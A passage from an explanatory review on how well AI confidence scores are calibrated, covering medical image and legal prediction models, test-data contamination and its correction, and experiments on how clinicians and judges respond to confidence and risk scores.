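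For guesses within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. A hospital that recalibrated a model on easy questions would therefore raise the model's confidence scores and make it more overconfident when doctors asked hard questions.

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained models to state better percentages about medical images. They generated ten answers to each question and used the share of correct answers as the confidence the model should have stated. They also repeated each question with a black image, with altered answer options, and with both. The training rewarded the model for lowering its confidence by as much as its accuracy fell. These are the results for MedGemma, a medical model with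 four billion parameters:

| Test | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (same source as the training questions) | 70.5%, 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.628, 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5%, 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.533, 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8%, 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.486, 0.514 |

A buyer who compared only ECEs would misjudge the results on both OmniMedVQA and MedXpertQA. On OmniMedVQA, the ECE became slightly worse, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better. On MedXpertQA, the hardest test, the ECE fell by almost three-quarters, but the AUROC stayed close to chance because the model had learned to state low confidence in general, not specifically for the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

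### The price of a confidence threshold

MedJev, a model that chooses between given answers to questions about medical images, shows how many cases a hospital might have to hand to clinicians if the model answered only when its confidence was high. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested it on 36,286 questions and found an ECE of 0.062. The Qwen2.5 model in the English exam test had a similar trade-off:

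| | MedJev | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.33% | 56.1% |
| Share answered above the threshold | 14.4% | 20% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 92.67% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 57% | 48% |

With this threshold, MedJev would answer about 5,200 questions and get about 380 of them wrong. Clinicians would have to answer the other 31,100, including about 17,800 that MedJev would have answered correctly. Even the answers above the threshold may not be reliable enough to use without review. If a clinician's review is always right, skipping it for these answers makes sense only when preventing one wrong answer is worth less than the effort of about 14 reviews.

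The trade-off could be worse in a hospital, because Zhang and colleagues trained MedJev on questions from the same four collections that supplied the test. In addition, 92% of the test questions came from PMC-VQA, whose questions are about figures in biomedical articles rather than a hospital's patients. MedJev's answers also depended on the order of the options. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options, accuracy on PMC-VQA fell by less than two percentage points, but about 9% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

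### Legal questions and predicted judgments

In *Large legal fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) profiled language models' tendency to invent law, but companies have since replaced the models available then. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three consumer products 60 scenarios in Indian contract law (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). They removed the names of the original cases and asked for a verdict, the legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

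| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy on ten scenarios about recently changed law | 70% | 60% | 50% |

Accuracy was between 80% and 100% on 20 scenarios about the basic rules for forming a contract. Perplexity made confident errors even though it searches the web for current sources before it answers.

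The rates in the top row correspond to 4, 9 and 19 errors in 60 scenarios. They are worrying, but they do not measure calibration, because they leave out the correct answers given with the same confidence. Nineteen errors would be much worse among 25 confident answers than among 60. The prompt also told each model to answer as a Supreme Court judge and reach a definitive verdict, which John and colleagues acknowledge may have raised its confidence. In the ten scenarios about changed law, ChatGPT and Meta AI differ by only two answers.

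Predicting judgments is more like predicting rearrest, since the outcome is on record. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each model estimated the probability that the court had found a violation. The AUROC was 0.830 for Claude, 0.851 for GPT-5.5 and 0.837 for a simple model based on word frequencies. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the language models had no clear advantage in ranking cases. Their ECEs were 0.158 and 0.205, but with so few cases, chance could account for up to about 0.09 of each.

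Saka had chosen the 200 cases so that half involved a violation, but the court found one in 89.8% of the full set of 1,000. If a score of 50% were correct in the balanced sample, the correct score for the same case in the full set would be about 90%. When Saka combined the models' scores for individual paragraphs using a formula that assumed the 89.8% rate, the mismatch raised the ECE on the balanced sample to about 0.46.

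Saka also set thresholds that let software decide the clearest cases and send the rest to a lawyer. In the full set, 96.8% of the automated decisions were right, and the wrong ones, which no lawyer would see, made up 0.5% of all cases. These rates imply that the software decided only about 16% of cases and would have been right about 86% of the time if it had decided every case, which is worse than always predicting a violation. The language models scored only the 200 cases, so these results apparently come from the word-frequency model.

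Some legal questions have no agreed answer to calibrate against. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested whether models could find passages in French court decisions that relied on a law without citing it. Expert annotators disagreed on a third of the passages, and every model had a higher ECE on those than on the rest. One model, LawMA-8B, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the disputed passages, compared with 6.0% of the others.

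### When the test is in the training data

Exam questions, journal figures and judgments are often public, so they may be in the huge amounts of internet text that developers use to train language models. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines contamination as unintended overlap between training and test data. The training data may contain only the question, or the answer as well. Some researchers also count reworded or translated copies.

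A contaminated test includes material from the training data, although users will mostly ask about new patients and new disputes. This is the reverse of the problem with a patient-wise split, which leaves returning patients out of the test.

A model can look better calibrated than it is if its training data included the test questions. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer and is right on 95% of the questions it has memorised but only 70% of new ones. If it has memorised 40% of the test, its accuracy will be 80% and its expected calibration error (ECE) 0.15. On new questions alone, its ECE would be 0.25. Someone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, but outsiders usually have to look for indirect signs in the model's output.

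The life tables behind LifeEval are public, so Michael and colleagues looked for signs that the models already knew them. They searched the written reasoning in 8,261 responses for keywords that suggested knowledge of the tables. The search flagged 76% of responses, many because of general remarks about life expectancy. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge each response, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 22%. The share was 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but zero for GPT-4o. Models were still overconfident on hard questions in the responses without such evidence.

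This screen would miss a model that used the tables without mentioning them, and the judge was one of the models in the study. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 35 of 751 responses remained, so the check provides little information about the models that had probably memorised the most.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a way for developers to correct the scores. The developer plants some test questions in the training data and holds others back. After training, the developer measures how predictable the model finds the text of each question, since memorised text is usually more predictable. Comparing the planted questions with the others shows how to convert that measurement into a probability, mᵢ, that the model has memorised question i. If yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

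corrected accuracy = Σ(1 − mᵢ)yᵢ / Σ(1 − mᵢ)

Suppose a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly: all 30 with m = 0.9 and 42 of the 70 with m = 0.1. The corrected accuracy is (3 + 37.8)/(3 + 63), or 62%.

This formula fails if the memorised questions were unusually hard, because the remaining ones are then too easy. A combined method therefore also estimates how the model would have done on the memorised questions, using another model's confidence as a guide to their difficulty. Wei and colleagues tested both methods on pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included test questions. In each simulated test, 30% of the questions came from the training data. The figures are typical errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, on a general exam benchmark:

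| Questions in the training data | No correction | Formula above | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

Correction greatly improved the estimate when the model had seen a randomly chosen set of questions many times, but made it much worse when the memorised questions were easy. The simple formula needed about ten planted questions, while estimating difficulty took several hundred. The experiments covered only exact copies, and outsiders cannot plant questions in a company's training data. The experiments also tested the correction only on accuracy, so it is unclear how well it would work on an ECE.

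### Cases decided before and after the training cut-off

A model cannot have memorised a judgment published after its training data ended. Comparing results on earlier and later cases can therefore reveal contamination, and Cheng and colleagues describe research that did this with general benchmarks. Saka's 200 cases do not allow the comparison, because the court had published all of them long before either language model was trained. Saka told the models to reason from the facts alone, but that does not stop them from using a remembered outcome. The word-frequency model learned from other cases and ranked these about as well, which suggests that the language models' results did not require memorisation. But the language models could still have used memory to make up for weaker reasoning.

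A fall in accuracy after the cut-off is not enough to prove contamination, because later cases may be harder or the law may have changed. A model that has never seen any of the test cases can serve as a control. An invented example shows the calculation:

| Cases | Language model | Word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|
| Decided before the cut-off | 85% | 75% |
| Decided after the cut-off | 74% | 71% |
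| Fall in accuracy | 11 points | 4 points |

The language model's accuracy could have fallen seven points further because it could no longer draw on memorized outcomes. But with 500 cases in each period, the 95% margin of error would also be about seven points. To test calibration, researchers would compare stated confidence with accuracy in each period. If confidence stayed at 85% while accuracy fell to 74%, the score would have been right only for judgments that might have been in the model's training data. The test would also have to block web searches, since a product like Perplexity could find the new judgment online.

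The scenarios about changed Indian law covered rules that Parliament amended in 2018, well before the models' training data ended, so that data probably included the new law. John and colleagues suggest that the much larger number of older judgments outweighed it. This remains a hypothesis, because they could not inspect the training data and the ten scenarios may have been harder.

### Remembered law as knowledge and as error

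A model can use memorized general knowledge without contaminating a test. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of judgments that a contract needs an offer and an acceptance can properly apply that rule to a new dispute, as a lawyer should. It can also use memorized life tables in LifeEval, since they are the right basis for predicting when someone will die. Memorization undermines a test when the model has stored the answer to that particular question, because it will have no stored answer for the user's next case. A researcher can check for this by changing a decisive fact and seeing whether the verdict changes as it should. If the model has only memorized the outcome, it will give the same verdict as before.

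Law that a model learned in training is harmful when it is no longer valid. In 2022, India's Supreme Court held in *Katta Sujatha Reddy v. Siddamsetty Infra Projects* that the 2018 amendment did not apply to earlier contracts. The court recalled that judgment in late 2024, which left the question open. John and colleagues argue that a reliable model should report this uncertainty instead of applying the 2022 ruling as settled law.

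None of the three kinds of confidence score reliably catches this error. If most of the training text repeats the old rule, the model may give it a high token probability, state high confidence in it and produce it every time someone asks. Medicine has the same problem when guidelines change. A model trained mainly on older texts could confidently give the threshold for blood-pressure medication that the 2025 US guideline replaced.

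## Experiments on how clinicians and judges use scores

A calibrated score helps only if people respond to it well. For a tool that gives answers, appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act rest on the assumption that users can often tell correct advice from wrong.

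These definitions fit a risk score less well. A 12% risk of sepsis is neither right nor wrong for one patient, and a doctor who treats a patient with that score has not over-relied on it just because the patient turns out not to have sepsis. Researchers have to judge reliance on a risk score over many decisions, by whether people act when the score is above the right threshold and hold back when it is below.

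### How studies measure reliance

Researchers often ask for a decision, show the advice and then let the person revise the decision. They know which advice is wrong, and in many experiments they made it wrong on purpose. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did this with 223 dermatologists, most of whom they recruited through a German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI rating and could move the slider. The AI was wrong about five of the 24. These are the results where the first decision and the advice differed in correctness:

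| First decision | Advice | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |

"Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in the first row that ended up right, 139/1,384, or 10%. "Relative self-reliance" is the same share for the second row, 487/569, or 86%. A high self-reliance score alone doesn't show that doctors used the advice well, because a doctor who ignored all of it would score 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance. Across all cases, accuracy rose from 64% to 65%. Following the AI every time would have given 79%.

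The dermatologists could not have used the displayed confidence to do better, because it was unrelated to whether the AI was right. The researchers placed each AI rating at random between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, so the AI always appeared 75% to 85% confident. This is close to its true accuracy of 79%, so the scores were almost calibrated on average.

Another measure, the weight of advice, records how far people move:

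weight of advice = (second rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

A dermatologist who moves from 70 to 73 after seeing a score of 83 gives that score a weight of 0.23. The average weight in this study was about 0.1, and it was slightly higher for right advice than for wrong advice. The table seems to contradict that difference, since wrong advice changed 14% of right decisions to wrong ones, while right advice corrected only 10% of wrong decisions. The scoring may explain this. Ratings from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, so a small move towards the middle could make a right decision wrong, while a doctor who had rated a cancer at 20 had to move past 60 to correct the decision.

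Reliance can be much higher in other settings. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) reports an experiment on retinal images in which trainees changed 75.4% of the preliminary decisions that disagreed with the AI's top prediction, and experts changed 42.6%. Asking for a first decision may also affect reliance, because people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given.

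### Clinicians who saw confidence scores

Only two of the 45 studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. The review covered studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. In one of the two, on diagnosing heart attacks from electrocardiograms, showing the AI's certainty improved performance overall, but performance fell when the tool appeared highly certain. In the other, on chest X-rays, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but did not help non-experts.

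In the wider review, wrong advice lowered performance in nine of ten studies. Explanations of the AI's reasoning improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. Only two studies measured over-reliance directly, by counting how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend that designers aim for trust that matches how much the tool can help a particular clinician, rather than trying to raise trust in general.

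*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first diagnosed ten images alone, then did four more rounds of ten with the AI's suggestions. From the second of these four rounds, they also saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis. High confidence scores raised trust but again led to over-reliance, and they lowered diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement with the AI, and clinicians took longer to decide.

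The study's design limits what we can conclude from this result. The AI was a real classifier with 81% accuracy, but that figure does not show whether its probabilities were calibrated. Images with low scores may also have been harder to diagnose, which would itself make clinicians slower. Clinicians had to enter their own diagnosis only if they rated their agreement with the AI below 3 out of 5, so accepting its suggestion was easier.

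AI support can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics worked with and without an AI assistant. On a five-point scale, junior clinicians' average confidence was 3.00 without the assistant and 3.69 with it, while senior clinicians' was 3.51 without it and 3.73 with it. Accuracy did not improve significantly, although a moderate gain could easily go undetected with only 16 participants.

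In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing AI output, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. Confidence rose far more often than it fell. No group read the images a second time without AI, so some of the rise may have come from the second reading itself.

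Clinicians' confidence can rise just as much when the AI is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism correctly in 62.5% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence was somewhat higher with the AI switched on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), and their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right. The tool did not show a certainty figure, but its developers plan to add one.

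### When the displayed confidence is misleading

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) deliberately made some of an AI's confidence labels misleading. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that answered ten of them correctly. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The label matched the answer's correctness in eight puzzles (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), was reversed in seven, and was medium in the other five.

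| | Label fits the answer | Label misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Automation bias here is how often people who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer, divided by how often they kept their own. Conservatism bias is how often people who had been wrong kept their answer, divided by how often they switched to the AI's right one. Values above 1 mean that the harmful response was more common. The largest effect was under-reliance, as people mostly kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one but labelled it "low".

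The label was right for only eight of the 15 puzzles marked high or low, little better than chance. Participants followed it anyway. They had no feedback to show them that it was unreliable, and doctors who rarely find out what happened to their patients are in a similar position.

The experiment tests discrimination at least as much as calibration, although Fregosi and colleagues describe it as a test of calibration. An AI that is usually wrong would be calibrated if it labeled every answer "low", but those labels would not help anyone pick out the right answers. All participants also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

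Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that making an AI seem more confident than it was could improve people's final accuracy, a result that *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also discusses. This makes sense when people rely too little on the AI. The dermatologists would have gained if a more forceful display had persuaded them to adopt more of the AI's answers, which were right more often than their own. But exaggerated confidence also makes wrong answers more persuasive, and it would be particularly risky for a score that doctors compare with a treatment threshold.

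### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment, of a kind rare in medicine, in which the score could affect real court decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for people who had been arrested, but gave it to the judge only in a randomly chosen half of cases. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests.

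Giving the judge the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behavior. Some evidence suggested that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky. It had little effect on racial differences. Detention hides what a defendant would have done if released, so Imai and colleagues also had to estimate effects separately for people who would and would not have offended, which requires assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

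A small average effect could mean that the judge ignored the scores, or that the scores mostly agreed with what the judge would have done without them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the same experiment by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail. Decisions based on the PSA alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge's own, so following the scores more closely would not necessarily have been better.

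Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for some people convicted of non-violent felonies. A low score comes with a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Judges' use of the scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter sentences for people with low ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

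One reason was that judges systematically gave leniency to young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending and received high scores from the tool. The judges may have judged the risk correctly and been lenient for a reason that a risk score does not measure. Courts have long treated youth as grounds for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame.

### How departures move the threshold

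Departures from a recommendation can change the threshold that applies in practice. Suppose a tool with calibrated scores recommends prison for anyone with a 30% risk of reoffending or more, and judges respond like this:

| Risk | Recommendation | Imprisoned, under 25 | Imprisoned, 25 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Alternative | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | Alternative | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | Prison | 25% | 80% |
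| 40% | Prison | 50% | 95% |

Judges imprison half of the younger people whose risk is 40% and half of the older people whose risk is 20%, although the official threshold is 30% for both groups. If these risks are taken as the judges' effective thresholds, the treatment-threshold formula gives a ratio of harm to benefit of 0.67 for the younger group and 0.25 for the older one. Assuming the benefit of preventing an offence is the same for both, the judges are acting as if needless imprisonment were about 2.7 times as harmful for a younger person.

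The same thing happens in a hospital if doctors get tired of false alarms. In the earlier antibiotics example, where the threshold is 10% and the benefit is nine times the harm, suppose doctors act only on scores of 20% or more. For each untreated patient with a true risk of 15%, the average loss is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85, or half the harm of one unnecessary treatment. Better calibration would not recover that loss. It could increase the loss if doctors had waited for 20% because they knew the old scores were double the true risk, and nobody told them when the scores were corrected.

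Clinicians and judges sometimes depart from a recommendation because they have information that the score lacks, as when a doctor treats a patient who scores 6% but looks seriously ill. To distinguish these departures from the use of a different threshold for everyone, researchers need to take people with the same score and compare outcomes between those for whom the decision-maker followed the recommendation and those for whom they did not. Treatment and detention affect those outcomes, so a simple comparison can mislead.

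### A minimum accuracy for nursing tools

If people rely on wrong advice, a hospital might ask how accurate a tool must be before they can use it safely. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, derives an answer from a simulation. With A as the AI's accuracy,

error = reliance × (1 − A)

For a novice nurse on a highly complex task, the published coefficients give reliance = 0.671 + 0.301A, where A is accuracy. At A = 0.894, reliance is 0.940 and the error rate is 0.940 × (1 − 0.894), or just under 10%. Keeping the error rate below 10% therefore requires an accuracy of about 0.89. An experienced nurse on a simple task would need only 0.806, under the model's assumption that experience and simplicity reduce reliance.

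All the reliance data came from experiments in which 3,502 laypeople recruited online, rather than nurses, predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The experiments provided nine data points for the link between accuracy and reliance. Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds and calls the thresholds illustrative.

For novices on complex tasks, the reliance data also hardly change the result. If nurses followed every recommendation, the error rate would be 1 − A, and the minimum accuracy would be 0.90. With the reliance data, the minimum is 0.894.

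The basic formula also assumes that nurses are always right when they overrule the AI. Tajima relaxes this in a second version, where R is reliance and c is the nurse's own accuracy:

error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − c)

If novices are right only 60% of the time on their own, the minimum AI accuracy rises to 0.917. If experienced nurses doing simple tasks are right 70% of the time or less on their own, no AI accuracy can bring the error rate below 10%, because they overrule even a perfect tool too often.

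A useful confidence score would lower the minimum accuracy the AI needs by helping nurses reject wrong advice. Tajima does not model such a score, but does test the effect of nurses catching some of the AI's errors. For a target below 20%, the minimum accuracy for novices on complex tasks falls from 0.779 to 0.516 if they correct half of the errors they would otherwise have accepted. A single accuracy requirement is therefore a poor substitute for testing how nurses respond to right and wrong advice.

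### Percentages, categories, hidden answers and referral

A displayed percentage lets users apply different thresholds to different decisions. A doctor might order a cheap test at a 5% risk but start a dangerous treatment only at 40%. This works only if the scores are calibrated near each threshold and users respond sensibly to them. Fregosi and colleagues chose categories instead because people interpret percentages differently. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as "high" and another treated it as "medium".

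A category is easier to read than a probability, but whoever sets the cutoffs has already made part of the decision. If "high" covers everything above 20%, a doctor cannot tell whether a patient's risk is above 40%. Showing the observed frequency next to the category would help. In the puzzle experiment, the words "high" and "low" strongly influenced people even though they carried almost no information, which is a reason not to show the words alone.

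Software can also hide its answer when its confidence is low, as Germany's mammography software does for scans between its two thresholds. Senoglu and colleagues argue that this spares clinicians from having to check doubtful suggestions and makes the remaining ones more reliable. The drawback is that some hidden answers would have been right. This drawback may be smaller than it seems, because people in the puzzle experiment mostly ignored right answers labelled "low". It also depends on how accurate the user is without the software. Advice that is right half the time is useless to an expert who is right 90% of the time, but it could help someone who would otherwise be right in a quarter of cases.

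What clinicians want from the software may also depend on why its confidence is low. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority. Respondents preferred a summary of the options when the evidence supported several treatments, but their preference shifted towards no recommendation when the AI was uncertain because it had data on too few similar patients.

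Automatic referral to a person removes the need for anyone to notice a low score. Most respondents in the same survey would not permit AI to prescribe on its own without this safeguard. Only 23.5% supported autonomous prescribing even for repeat prescriptions of low-risk drugs to patients without complex conditions. These are stated preferences, so they do not show whether referral would prevent errors or whether busy reviewers would approve whatever the AI proposed.

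The evidence favours showing routine risk scores as a percentage with a stated threshold and, for tools that give answers, withholding the low-confidence ones. Both recommendations are partly inference, because none of these experiments compared all four designs. Withholding and referral also fail when a wrong answer has high confidence. If memorisation lowers a returning patient's sepsis score from a correct 5% to 2%, software that refers only uncertain cases would rate the patient as more clearly healthy, and a doctor would have less reason to look again.

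### From test cases to patients and defendants

Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated or laboratory settings, and two took place in real clinics. Twelve used a simulated AI. Only one followed clinicians' decisions over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance, although people normally adjust their trust as they learn how often a tool is right.

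Test cases also leave out much of a clinician's work. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports experiments on physicians, points out that doctors in practice also consider a patient's history and other illnesses, and usually have more than two possible actions. Participants were not told whether the AI had been validated and may have assumed it had. Over-reliance could therefore be lower in practice when doctors have other evidence to check the advice against, or higher when they have less time.

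Better answers on tests may not lead to better outcomes for patients. Jackson and colleagues cite studies of tools in live use, including a randomised trial of advice on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children. Clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgment, and patients' outcomes did not change. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review of remote care, rates the certainty of the evidence as low for improved diagnosis and very low for effects on referrals and testing.

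The Dane County experiment avoids the problem of artificial cases, since the judges' decisions affected whether real people went free. But the PSA's scores are not probabilities, so the experiment did not test how judges would respond to a calibrated percentage.
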